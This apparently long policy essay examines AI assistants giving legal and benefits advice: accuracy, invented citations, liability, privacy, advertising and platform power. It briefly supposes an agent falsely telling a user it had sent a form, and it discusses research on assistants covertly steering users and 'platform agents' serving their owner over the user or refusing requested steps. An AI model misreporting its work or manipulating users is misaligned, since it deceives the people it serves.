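No official statistics record how many submissions people write with AI. The federal government told the Bundestag in a reply that it had no concrete evidence of a recent increase. But the president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview with Rath (2026) in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* that AI-driven urgent cases could block the courts. The newspaper taz reported that the state justice ministers called for countermeasures in November 2026, possibly including a fee.

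A fee would also deter people with good cases. According to the figures Sell cites, about a third of court cases against jobcentres in 2025 led to at least a partial correction. The NRV suggests an assisted online application instead. A form with fields for the decision, the date and the reason for urgency could spare judges some of the 20-page submissions.

### How accurate the legal answers are

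In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of ChatGPT, three specialised legal products and practising lawyers on American legal research questions. ChatGPT's answers were accurate about 80% of the time and the lawyers' about 71%. The specialised products were about as accurate as ChatGPT but cited better sources. Developers have since released stronger models. The test used the precise questions of legal research, so it can't show whether an assistant would ask the California tenant for her lease and receipts before answering.

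Specialised products also make mistakes. In tests run in 2024 and published in 2025, researchers at Stanford and Yale found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported information in 17% to 33% of answers. Some answers cited real cases that didn't support the claim, an error that a person without legal training would find harder to detect than a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

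People may not be cautious enough to check legal advice from an AI. In experiments published in 2025, Eike Schneiders and colleagues showed 288 people legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. Participants were more willing to act on the model's advice when they didn't know which was which, and about equally willing to act on either when they did.

### Invented citations

The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases around the world involving AI errors such as invented rulings. It held more than 1,300 cases by April 2026, according to Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI Dokumente* (2026). The true number must be higher, because a case enters the database only after a court notices the error and records it.

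Courts sometimes punish people without lawyers for these errors. TechRound's *AI gave everyone a lawyer now the courts are drowning* counts at least 24 whom courts have fined over AI use since mid-2023, including one fined $1,500 in Illinois in March 2026. That is few compared with the tens of thousands of self-represented cases each year, but a $1,500 fine would cost the California tenant more than half a month's rent, while the company whose assistant invented the ruling would pay nothing.

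Lawyers who cite rulings that don't exist can be referred to their regulators as well as fined. In an English homelessness case against Haringey council, a barrister cited five such rulings. She denied having used AI. In 2025 a judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each, and the High Court later referred them to their regulators. The regulators could investigate how the citations got into the case and restrict the lawyers' right to practise.

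### What a lawyer owes a client

A lawyer who represents a tenant facing eviction must be competent to handle the case, keep her information confidential and put her interests first. The lawyer can't also represent her landlord, whereas an AI assistant can help both sides of the same case. If the lawyer misses a deadline, the tenant can sue for negligence and complain to a regulator that can bar the lawyer from practising. English solicitors must also carry insurance to compensate clients, but most American states don't require lawyers to have it.

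People who use an AI assistant have a contract with the company that provides it, and the terms usually warn against relying on the assistant's answers. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. A tenant without a lawyer most needs advice about her own case, but asking ChatGPT for it breaks these rules, even if ChatGPT answers.

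She also can't be sure that her chats will stay private. Legal privilege generally prevents an opponent from seeing what a client tells a lawyer in confidence. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that this privilege didn't cover documents that Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, had produced with Claude. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. A separate protection for material prepared for litigation didn't apply either, because Heppner had acted without instructions from his lawyers.

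That month a magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result for Sohyon Warner, who was suing her former employer without a lawyer. The company wanted to see records of her ChatGPT use, but the judge refused, treating the material as her own preparation for the case and ChatGPT as a tool.

The rulings are compatible because Heppner faced criminal charges and had lawyers, while the civil rules protect material that a party prepares for her own case. But neither decision binds other courts. If the tenant typed that the notice had arrived on Monday and asked whether she could say Wednesday, her landlord's lawyer might be able to read those messages.

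### Who may sell legal help

In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. According to the complaint, a woman who had settled a disability claim with the insurer used ChatGPT to try to reopen it, and sent the court many meritless filings. Licensing rules exist mainly to protect clients from bad advice, but in this case the user's opponent sued, seeking to recover its legal costs.

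A bill introduced in New York's Senate in 2025 would let users sue a company if its chatbot gave substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if the company had included a disclaimer. The company could reduce its risk by improving the advice, but refusing to answer would be cheaper and safer. If companies refused, users would lose good advice as well as bad.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of misleadingly advertising its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its product was as good as a human lawyer. An order finalised in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence. The order doesn't set a standard for legal answers, and it gives little protection to users of general assistants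 not advertised as lawyers.

In a supervised experiment that began in 2020, Utah's Supreme Court lets approved businesses offer legal services that the usual rules would forbid, including services provided by software. The businesses must report data, and the regulator looks for people who got a poor legal result, failed to use their rights or bought help they didn't need. This gives the regulator evidence of harm that it would never get from ordinary chats with ChatGPT, but only about businesses that apply.

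In 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised an AI-based law firm, Garfield AI, under existing rules. The firm helps people and businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The client must approve each step, and the system may not propose case law, which removes the most obvious source of invented citations. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's work, and the firm must have insurance.

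This comes closest to giving an AI user what a lawyer's client has. It works partly because debt claims are repetitive and the firm handles nothing else. It helps creditors, not debtors. If regulated services grow first where claims are easy to standardise, creditors may get insured AI help while their debtors rely on a general chatbot.

### Compared with no help

The best evidence on legal help in eviction cases predates ChatGPT. In a Massachusetts trial published in 2013, James Greiner and colleagues studied tenants who had all received some coaching with their court forms. Lawyers then offered full representation to a randomly chosen group. About two thirds of that group kept their homes, compared with about a third of the others. A companion trial in a specialised housing court found no clear difference.

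An AI assistant's help is more like coaching than legal representation, so it is likely to be a poor substitute for a lawyer when tenants need someone to argue for them. But most tenants have no lawyer, and some would not even file a response without help.

Whether an assistant helps more tenants than it harms can depend on how many would have missed the response deadline without it. Suppose it helps 60% of those tenants meet the deadline but misleads 10% of the others into missing it. If 50 of 100 tenants would have missed the deadline, the assistant helps 30 and harms 5. If only 10 would have missed it, the assistant helps 6 and harms 9.

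The federal data gives some indication of who the new litigants are. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the freely drafted complaints with strong signs of AI came from people making their first appearance, compared with 70% of the others. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to pay, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the increase wasn't concentrated among the poorest. The number with a waiver still rose by about 30% because the total grew so much.

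## Who is responsible when an assistant gives wrong official information

Suppose a grandmother asks an assistant whether she can claim Guardian's Allowance, and it wrongly answers that she can't. A year later a neighbour tells her that she has qualified all along. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, runs the allowance and backdates claims by up to three months. She gets 13 weeks of arrears and loses the other 39 weeks, worth about £895 at £22.95 a week.

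If a person loses money because an assistant gave her wrong official information, whether anyone owes her compensation depends partly on who ran the assistant. But even people misled by a human official often have no right to compensation.

### When an official gives the wrong advice

Charles Richmond, a former welder for the US Navy, received a disability pension for poor eyesight. He also drove a school bus, and would lose the pension if he earned 80% or more of his old job's current pay. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much overtime he could take. The specialist told him that the limit mattered only if he reached it two years running, and gave him an official form that confirmed this. But the form dated from 1981, and in 1982 Congress had cut the period to one year. Richmond worked the overtime and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

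In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government didn't have to pay Richmond for the months of pension he lost by following wrong official advice. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if a statute authorises it, and the statute denied him his pension for those months. The majority reasoned that if wrong advice could override a statute, officials who disliked a restriction could undo it by misinforming people. Richmond couldn't have sued for damages either, because the law that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongs excludes misrepresentation.

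Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument "nothing but a red herring". He argued that Congress had already funded the pension scheme, so the question was how to apply its rules.

The majority also feared that liability would lead to "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and that people who couldn't afford private advisers would lose most. That fear is reasonable for chatbots too, since a government liable for every error could make its assistant refuse more questions. But under the Court's rule, the person who asked bears the cost of each mistake, and many people who depend on free advice can't afford to lose six months of a pension.

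In 1989 Congress created a remedy for people who miss out on Social Security benefits because of wrong advice. The Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* gives an example in which an employee wrongly tells a widow of 60 that she must wait until 62. When she applies, the agency can treat her claim as if she had made it at 60. She needs some evidence besides her own word, and an agency employee must have given the wrong information in reply to a specific question.

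The Social Security Administration's *Misinformation* (2023), a manual for staff, doesn't count information from other government agencies or general information on the agency's own website as misinformation. A widow misled by ChatGPT would get nothing under this rule. One misled by America.gov probably wouldn't either, because the Social Security Administration doesn't run it and a chatbot is not an employee.

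British benefit rules also distinguish between sources of advice. Under older rules for jobseeker's allowance, a claim could be up to three months late if an official had led the claimant to believe it would fail. Advice from a solicitor, a local council or Citizens Advice could also excuse the delay, but only if it was in writing. According to the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, the Upper Tribunal (2012) backdated a woman's claim after HMRC and then the Department for Work and Pensions had misinformed her.

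In *AB v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2018), the Upper Tribunal ruled against a claimant who had received bad advice from A4e, a private company the government paid to help people find work. A4e's adviser had told him to stop claiming once he accepted a job as a taxi driver, but the job depended on a criminal records check and never started. The judge ruled that an A4e adviser was not an official of the department, whether or not the claimant had reasonably thought so. The company had no power to decide benefit claims and so, by implication, no official role in explaining who qualified. By that reasoning, advice from GOV.UK Chat might not count as official either, since the assistant makes no decisions.

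Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can be backdated by at most one month, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Backdating Guidance*. Backdating is allowed only for reasons listed in the regulations, such as disability or illness, and wrong advice isn't one of them. The department's helpline told Martin Paterson that he had to wait three months before claiming. He claimed seven weeks later, with help from a jobcentre, and the department paid him only from the date of his claim.

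In the Upper Tribunal's *Martin Paterson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), the judge sent Paterson's case back to a lower tribunal, which must decide whether his phone call amounted to a claim or to a request for help with one. Either could give him an earlier start date, but the helpline's error alone would not. Paterson also asked for compensation, which the judge had no power to order.

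If an HMRC adviser had misled the grandmother, her best hope would be a discretionary payment. She could complain to HMRC, then to an independent adjudicator, and then, through her MP, to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. The Ombudsman can recommend compensation but can't order it. In 2024 it recommended £1,000 to £2,950 each for women because DWP had been slow to tell them their state pension age was rising. The government apologised for the delay but refused to pay.

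### When official guidance binds the government

English courts sometimes hold a public body to what it has told people, under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. Monckton Chambers' *The Quick Guide to Legitimate Expectation in Tax Cases* (2018) explains that HMRC can create such an expectation through general guidance or through a ruling for one taxpayer. The statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The law firm RPC's *Aozora GMAC Investment Ltd* notes that this test applies to published guidance as well as individual rulings. Even when a statement passes the test, HMRC can depart from it unless doing so would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power (Monckton Chambers' *Taxation and protection for legitimate expectation* (2014)).

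The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Davies and another) v The Commissioners* (2011) concerned a booklet about who counted as resident in Britain for tax. Several taxpayers who had moved abroad argued that the booklet was more generous than the law and that they had relied on it. The judges agreed that the booklet bound the tax authority, HMRC, but most read it as requiring a "distinct break" with life in Britain, and the taxpayers lost.

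The doctrine is still more generous than the American rule, because it can stop HMRC from collecting tax that a statute would otherwise allow, but it would probably not help the grandmother. If an official assistant's answers came with a warning that they could be wrong, a court might treat the warning as a "relevant qualification". *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn*, a summary of another tax case, adds that the promise must not prevent the authority from carrying out its statutory duties, and the three-month limit on backdating is set by law. She would also have to seek judicial review in the High Court, which could easily cost more than £895.

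### Official tools that users can't rely on

Government chatbots raised these problems before they used language models. Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, surveyed automated tools across the American federal government and interviewed the officials who ran them. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned the research.

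Blank and Osofsky describe two kinds of tool. Emma, the immigration agency's chatbot, works out the topic of a question and gives everyone the same prepared text about it. The tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant asks a series of questions and then gives what looks like a personal answer. Both tools present complicated law as if it were simple without changing the law itself, a practice Blank and Osofsky call "simplexity". Emma, for example, tells permanent residents that trips abroad of less than a year usually don't affect their status, but doesn't ask about their circumstances.

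Officials kept answers short because their tests and user feedback showed that people ignored long ones. They were also confident in the content because lawyers and other staff had approved it in advance. One official told the researchers that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate". But an approved sentence can still mislead someone if it leaves out the exception that applies to them.

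All the officials agreed that users had no legal right to rely on the answers. Some believed that users didn't rely on them in practice, which is hard to believe when the alternatives are so poor. In 2021, the tax authority's staff answered only 11% of calls. Taxpayers who get their tax wrong by following its online tool must still pay what they owe. They may also have trouble avoiding a penalty, because one common defence requires them to have relied on formal law, such as a regulation or a court decision. People who can pay an adviser to read the formal law are therefore better protected than those who use the free tool.

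Blank and Osofsky propose that an agency should be bound by statements it words identically for everyone, provided they don't conflict with formal law. Answers that depend on what users type in should not bind it, because people could enter false facts to get the answer they want. But users who reasonably relied on either kind should be able to use that reliance as a defence against a penalty. The Conference adopted a weaker version, published in the Federal Register (2022), which asks agencies to "consider whether" good-faith reliance should count as a defence and to tell users what they decide.

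This scheme fits assistants built on language models badly. GOV.UK Chat writes a new answer to every question, so almost everything it tells people depends on what they typed, and its answers would rarely bind anyone under the proposal. A penalty defence also wouldn't help the grandmother, because she broke no rule.

### The airline that had to stand by its chatbot

Companies can't always easily avoid responsibility for what their chatbots tell customers. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of getting the ticket. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline refused to refund the difference between that and the reduced fare.

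*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. To win, Moffatt had to prove five things: that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making the statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer.

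Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the company responsible for all the information on the site. He reasoned that customers didn't need to check one part of the site against another, because they had no reason to think one was more accurate. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

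The *Moffatt* decision does not bind other courts. Steve Hedley, a legal scholar in Ireland, describes the case as "low-level" and its analysis as superficial (Hedley 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards it as an incremental extension of earlier law on companies' automated tools. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal the relevant terms, a mistake another company would be unlikely to make.

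Like Air Canada with its chatbot, a government with an assistant would be explaining its own rules through its own service. But the grandmother hasn't bought anything from HMRC, so a court would need another basis for a duty of care.

The reasoning is even harder to apply to a third party's assistant. If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about bereavement fares, the false statement would have come from OpenAI's assistant, and OpenAI did not sell him the ticket. He would have had to show that it was reasonable to rely on a general assistant even though OpenAI warns against this in its terms. A court would also have to decide how much checking is reasonable for a product that answers questions about every airline and every government, when an airline can check its chatbot's answers against its own fare rules. A claim of carelessness would be strongest if the assistant answered a common benefits question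 from memory when it could have fetched the official page.

### One missed claim under three arrangements

The grandmother's position therefore depends on the arrangement. If she asked a private assistant, HMRC can reply that its own page was correct. If the page was out of date, as with the £13 charity fee, she can complain about the page, but she has to show that it caused the assistant's mistake.

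A government assistant involves two public bodies. The Government Digital Service runs the tool, while HMRC administers the allowance and rejects the late part of her claim. Each could blame the other, but ministers answer for both in parliament. The company that supplies the model has a contract with the government but not with her.

An agent's mistake could be a failure to act. Suppose the agent told her it had sent the form when the website had blocked it. Her case against the company may be stronger than it would be over a wrong answer, especially if she paid for the service, because the company took on a particular task and didn't do it. But HMRC would have no record of a claim, and she would have to prove what the agent told her.

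| Source of the mistake | Who must explain | To which forum | Remedy for the lost £895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC adviser | HMRC | Adjudicator, Ombudsman, High Court | Discretionary payment; a court is unlikely to order one |
| Private assistant | The company, if she sues or a regulator investigates | Civil court, consumer regulator | Damages, if she can prove breach of contract or negligence |
| Government assistant | Government Digital Service for the answer; HMRC for its page and the late claim | Parliament, Ombudsman, High Court | Probably the same as for an HMRC adviser, but untested |
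| Agent | The company for the failed task; she must explain the delay to HMRC | Civil court for the company; tribunal for the benefit | Damages from the company, if she can prove the failure |

### Suing the company

Her first obstacle would be the contract. OpenAI's standard American terms have limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater, and required arbitration for most disputes. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240.

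British consumers have more protection. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, and a company can't use its terms to remove that right. Courts can also refuse to enforce unfair terms. But someone using a free version has fewer rights, and a company could argue that a reasonable customer expects a general assistant to make some mistakes.

She could instead claim negligence, though English courts are cautious about carelessness that costs people only money. Since a 1963 ruling about a bank's reference for one of its customers, courts have mainly asked whether the person who gave the information took responsibility for it and whether the other person reasonably relied on it. The bank won that case because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A warning under a chat window could have a similar effect, although consumer law requires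 such notices to be fair.

Warnings about errors helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in the US state of Georgia in 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued over ChatGPT output that falsely called him an accused embezzler. The judge rejected the claim for several reasons, including that the journalist using ChatGPT had received warnings that it could be wrong. Defamation law has its own tests, but a company could make much the same argument about a user who relied on a wrong answer about benefits.

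In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law also gives websites immunity by preventing courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts false advice about benefits on a forum, the forum's owner usually isn't liable. An assistant writes its own answer, so its developer looks more like the author. The law's two main sponsors have said that Section 230 doesn't cover generative AI. A company would have a better argument for immunity if its assistant had quoted a false sentence from another website word for word. Even if the company had no immunity, a user would have to prove negligence or some other wrong.

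Public authorities can bring cases that individuals can't afford. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints concern delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

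These suits could lead to penalties or changes in how OpenAI designs and advertises its product, without each user having to show a loss. They don't concern wrong answers about benefits. A state could bring a similar case over official information if a company advertised its assistant as a reliable guide to government while knowing that it wasn't. A case against a company that had made no such promise would be harder to bring.

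The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the previous rules.

However, the Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for their work. It does not cover purely financial loss. If a fault in an assistant destroyed someone's family photographs, the owner could have a claim under the Directive. Someone in the grandmother's position who lost a year's benefit would have to rely on her country's ordinary law of contract or negligence. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault easier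 to prove in some AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Neither measure would have helped in Britain, which has left the EU.

In practice, the size of the loss may matter more than any of these rules. Someone could bring a claim for £895 in the small claims court without a lawyer, but proving that a company was careless might require an expert in how its system retrieves documents, and that expert would cost more than the claim is worth.

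### Where public scrutiny stops

People with small losses usually turn to an ombudsman, because the service is free and the investigator collects the evidence. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can ask HMRC for its call recordings and internal guidance, but it can't investigate OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer that misled claimants. Britain has ombudsmen for some private industries, including banking and energy, but none for AI assistants.

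British freedom of information law has a similar boundary. Anyone can ask the Government Digital Service for GOV.UK Chat's test results. The law also covers information that a contractor holds on a public body's behalf, so outsourcing the system doesn't automatically put its records out of reach, though the government can sometimes withhold commercially sensitive material. But the public can't use the law to ask Google how often its AI summaries misstate British benefit rules. Only a regulator or court with the necessary powers could require Google to answer.

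Public auditors can examine whether a department spent its money well on an assistant, including whether the department tested the product before buying it. They have no spending to audit when a private assistant costs the department nothing, even if it answers far more questions about the department's rules.

Under data protection law in Britain and the EU, a user can ask a private company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which should include conversations linked to their account. The copy might prove what the assistant told them, but it wouldn't show how many other people got the same answer. The company may also have deleted the conversation before the user asks for it.

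The case for extending scrutiny to assistants is stronger for their records and error rates than for the content of every answer. A newspaper that misstates a benefit rule doesn't answer to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, and few people would want it to, so one could argue that assistants shouldn't either. But an assistant gives each answer in private, so other people can't see its mistakes and write in to correct them, as they can with a newspaper's.

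### Error reports, records and tests

The Administrative Conference recommends that agencies let users report errors in official tools, publish an archive explaining corrections, and give people dated records of their conversations. These proposals cover only federal agencies, but private companies could adopt similar ones.

Error reports work best when they come from people who know the rules, because someone who believes a wrong answer won't report it. An HMRC official or a benefits adviser can recognise the mistake, so the company that provides the assistant should give them a way to report it and commit to replying by a deadline. The company would also have to ask the assistant the same question in different words, because an assistant that gets one version right may still get another wrong. If the company published the report and the result, other departments could see whether it had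 acted.

Existing duties to report AI incidents are meant for severe harms. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. A lost benefit payment would not normally qualify, even if the same mistake affected thousands of people.

Records would help with almost every remedy. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the Social Security Administration gives most weight to written evidence. In Paterson's case, the papers conflicted about whether his local council had also misinformed him. An assistant could give users a dated copy of each conversation about a public service, listing the model version and the pages it used. The company could add a digital signature, which would show if anyone later changed the text.

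It makes more sense for users to keep these records than for companies to store them all for years. Questions about benefits can reveal illness, debt or a death in the family, and a large store of them would be valuable to thieves and to lawyers on the other side of a dispute. But people save records only if they expect trouble. A company could keep its own copy for a limited period, such as a year, and delete it earlier if the user asked.

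Chalkidis and colleagues want to go further and record the legal reasoning behind each answer. They argue that a municipality or caseworker can't reasonably be held accountable for a chatbot's answer unless shown valid legal reasoning for it. This is fair to a caseworker who had no say in the choice of system. But a municipality chooses its chatbot, and it shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by choosing one that can't explain its answers. Rivers held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot without needing to know how it worked.

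Outside testing can find errors that nobody has reported. The Open Data Institute's benchmark found two false claims about Guardian's Allowance without anyone having to lose money first. Testers need many questions about each benefit to find less common errors. If an assistant gets 5% of questions about the allowance wrong, 30 independent questions have a 79% chance of producing at least one error, compared with 23% for five questions. Test results also go out of date when a company changes its model, so the tests would have to be repeated after each major update.

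A regulator could require companies to take part in such tests and publish the results for each major area of public information. It would also need the power to order corrections, because a company can ignore a bad published score. Tests and error reports would not, however, compensate the grandmother for her £895.

The government could accept late claims from people who can show that an assistant misled them. The old rules for jobseeker's allowance already excused some people who had relied on written advice from outside government. Accepting these claims would cost less than it seems. The grandmother met every other condition for her allowance, so HMRC would have paid her the £895 anyway if the assistant had answered correctly.

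Some people would try to abuse such a rule by inventing a conversation or feeding the assistant false facts. HMRC could check the facts against its own records, but it would need the company's help to confirm that the conversation was real.

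## The power of assistant companies over access

An assistant company can influence whether people reach a public body even if it publishes nothing false. For example, it can leave out a source or put a paid offer beside the answer. It also keeps a record of what people ask.

### Choosing sources and refusing questions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee who had added it without approval. That one line was enough to exclude a whole category of reporting, and outsiders learned of it only because users could see Grok's instructions. Grok is one of the two models that America.gov uses.

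Search engines have used the same power for profit. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service above its rivals', and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Those rivals could see where they appeared in the results, whereas an assistant's answer has no stable ranking to inspect.

A company can also block its assistant from answering questions on a subject. Before the 2024 elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about voting and candidates, and the assistant referred people to Google Search instead. This was probably sensible, since later tests found that many election answers were wrong. But Google alone decided which questions to block, and no election authority had to approve the list.

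### Defaults, partners and paying customers

Most people start with whatever is already on their phone. Evidence in an American competition case showed that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mainly to Apple and other partners, to be the default search engine. Assistants are now part of similar deals. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would power a new version of Siri, the assistant built into iPhones.

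App stores give a company even firmer control, since Apple can keep an app off most iPhones by rejecting it. But Apple tells the developer, who can change the app or appeal, whereas a charity isn't told when an assistant doesn't use its advice page.

Partnerships can send people to a good source. In 2024, when Americans asked ChatGPT how to vote, it referred them to CanIVote.org, a site run by the association of state officials who oversee elections. A deal could also send people to a company that charges for help with official forms, and they would see the recommendation but not the deal. News licensing deals may similarly affect which outlets people hear from.

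Assistant companies give paying customers more help. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people on the free plan could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. Drafting a benefit appeal could easily take more than ten messages, and someone who has lost a benefit may not have $20 a month for a subscription. But a cheaper model isn't necessarily worse at this work. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, had the highest average score in the Open Data Institute's benchmark.

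### The record of what people ask

Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. It left out the EU, Britain and South Korea at first. It also promised not to use conversations about certain subjects, which included health, religion and politics but not rent arrears.

Courts can also order companies to keep or disclose these records. In the New York Times's copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats that users had deleted, and later to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a tax debt couldn't have expected a newspaper's lawsuit to affect how long OpenAI kept the question.

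### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used its ad service, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. With 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week, that is less than a dollar a year per person. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so OpenAI has a strong incentive to earn more from people who don't pay.

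When OpenAI announced the ads in January, it promised to label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also promised not to show conversations to advertisers or sell them users' data, and to keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. It isn't clear whether a question about Guardian's Allowance, which concerns money and bereavement, would count as sensitive.

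ChatGPT's answers and ads come from separate systems. Software searches for ads that match the conversation, much as retrieval finds pages that match a question. A language model also reads the chat and proposes ads. The ad system interprets what the user wants from several messages and then runs an auction among advertisers, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

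This design keeps a fault in the advertising system from delaying the answer, and it fits OpenAI's promise of independence. But it doesn't prove that the promise holds, because OpenAI could still train the answering model to favour topics or products that attract advertisers. Even if the promise holds, the conversation still influences the ad.

OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced better tools for advertisers to measure what their ads achieve. Users would need to know whether answers change when advertisers start paying, and an outside body would have to measure this for the result to be convincing.

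Google sells ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, while Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude ad-free.

For years, copycat websites bought search ads above official pages and charged people for things the government provided free or for less, such as European health insurance cards. Google now restricts who may advertise help with official documents. An ad in an assistant could be more persuasive than a search ad if it appeared just after the user had explained which document she needed.

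### Whether sponsored content steers people

In a 2024 experiment, Tobias Werner and colleagues found that a conversational AI model could significantly shift people's product preferences without their noticing. Brian Tang and colleagues tested a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its answers. Their 179 participants had trouble spotting the ads and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones.

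Both experiments tested advertising inside the answer, which OpenAI has promised to avoid. They show why that promise matters, but they did not measure how much a labelled ad below an answer influences people. They also involved ordinary products. Someone might be more careful with a benefit claim, or less careful if a deadline were close.

Ranking alone can influence people too. In experiments published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters search results ranked to favour one candidate, and the voters' preferences shifted towards that candidate by 20% or more. Those voters used a search engine built for the study and had little other information, so the effect in a real campaign is probably smaller.

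### One answer for a person the system knows

When an assistant leaves out an official page, the user has no link to click and no sign that anything is missing, whereas a search engine that ranks the page fourth still shows it. People seldom click the sources in AI summaries, so even a cited page may go unread. The company also controls the wording of the answer. "You may qualify" and "You probably don't qualify" can both be defensible answers to the same vague question, but the first is far more likely to lead to a claim.

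People also tend to tell an assistant more about themselves than they tell a search engine. A grandmother might type "guardian's allowance" into a search engine but tell an assistant that her daughter has died, that she has taken in her grandson and that she is behind on the rent. The assistant needs some of this to give a good answer, but the same details would help a lender decide when to offer her an expensive loan.

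*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that what an assistant knows about its user changes how manipulation works. Existing ad systems rely on statistics about millions of people and have little effect on any one of them, as the low click rates on targeted ads suggest. An agent that had handled someone's email, shopping and official forms for years could tailor its influence to that person. People also tend to give more weight to advice from someone they trust than to a message from a stranger. The prediction is reasonable, but experiments lasting a few minutes can't test what happens over years.

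### Agents that serve the user

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar compare intermediaries by whether they represent one side or mediate between two sides, whose interests they advance, and how much they determine what the two sides can do. A lawyer should represent one client and put that client first. Today's large platforms mediate between buyers and sellers, take a share and set the terms.

Most early agents are expected to be "platform agents", which act in the interests of the company that controls them. Large platforms already have the users, data and money, and can buy or obstruct smaller rivals. A platform agent could favour its owner's services or those of firms that pay the owner. It could also enforce the company's rules before a user has done anything, by refusing to carry out a step the user requests.

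Kapoor and colleagues propose an alternative, the "agent advocate", which would act only for its user. It might run on the user's own computer or on an encrypted private server, so that the user could see what it did and control its data. They want governments to fund computing power and capable models that no platform owns, and regulators to stop platforms from blocking users' agents. They also want open standards that let agents from different suppliers work together. Each agent would carry credentials that describe what it can do and identify, probably under a pseudonym, a person or company responsible for it. Independent clearinghouses would check dealings between agents and offer a remedy when one cheated another.

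They consider several objections. Agents may stay too unreliable for wide use, and people may prefer the convenience of a platform's own product. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal. A company that begins by serving its users may also change course when it wants more profit. They reply that these obstacles are the reason for public support, and that even a partial move towards agent advocates would help. But public money for models wouldn't remove the profit motive of the companies that build agents on them, so the objection about profit remains strong.

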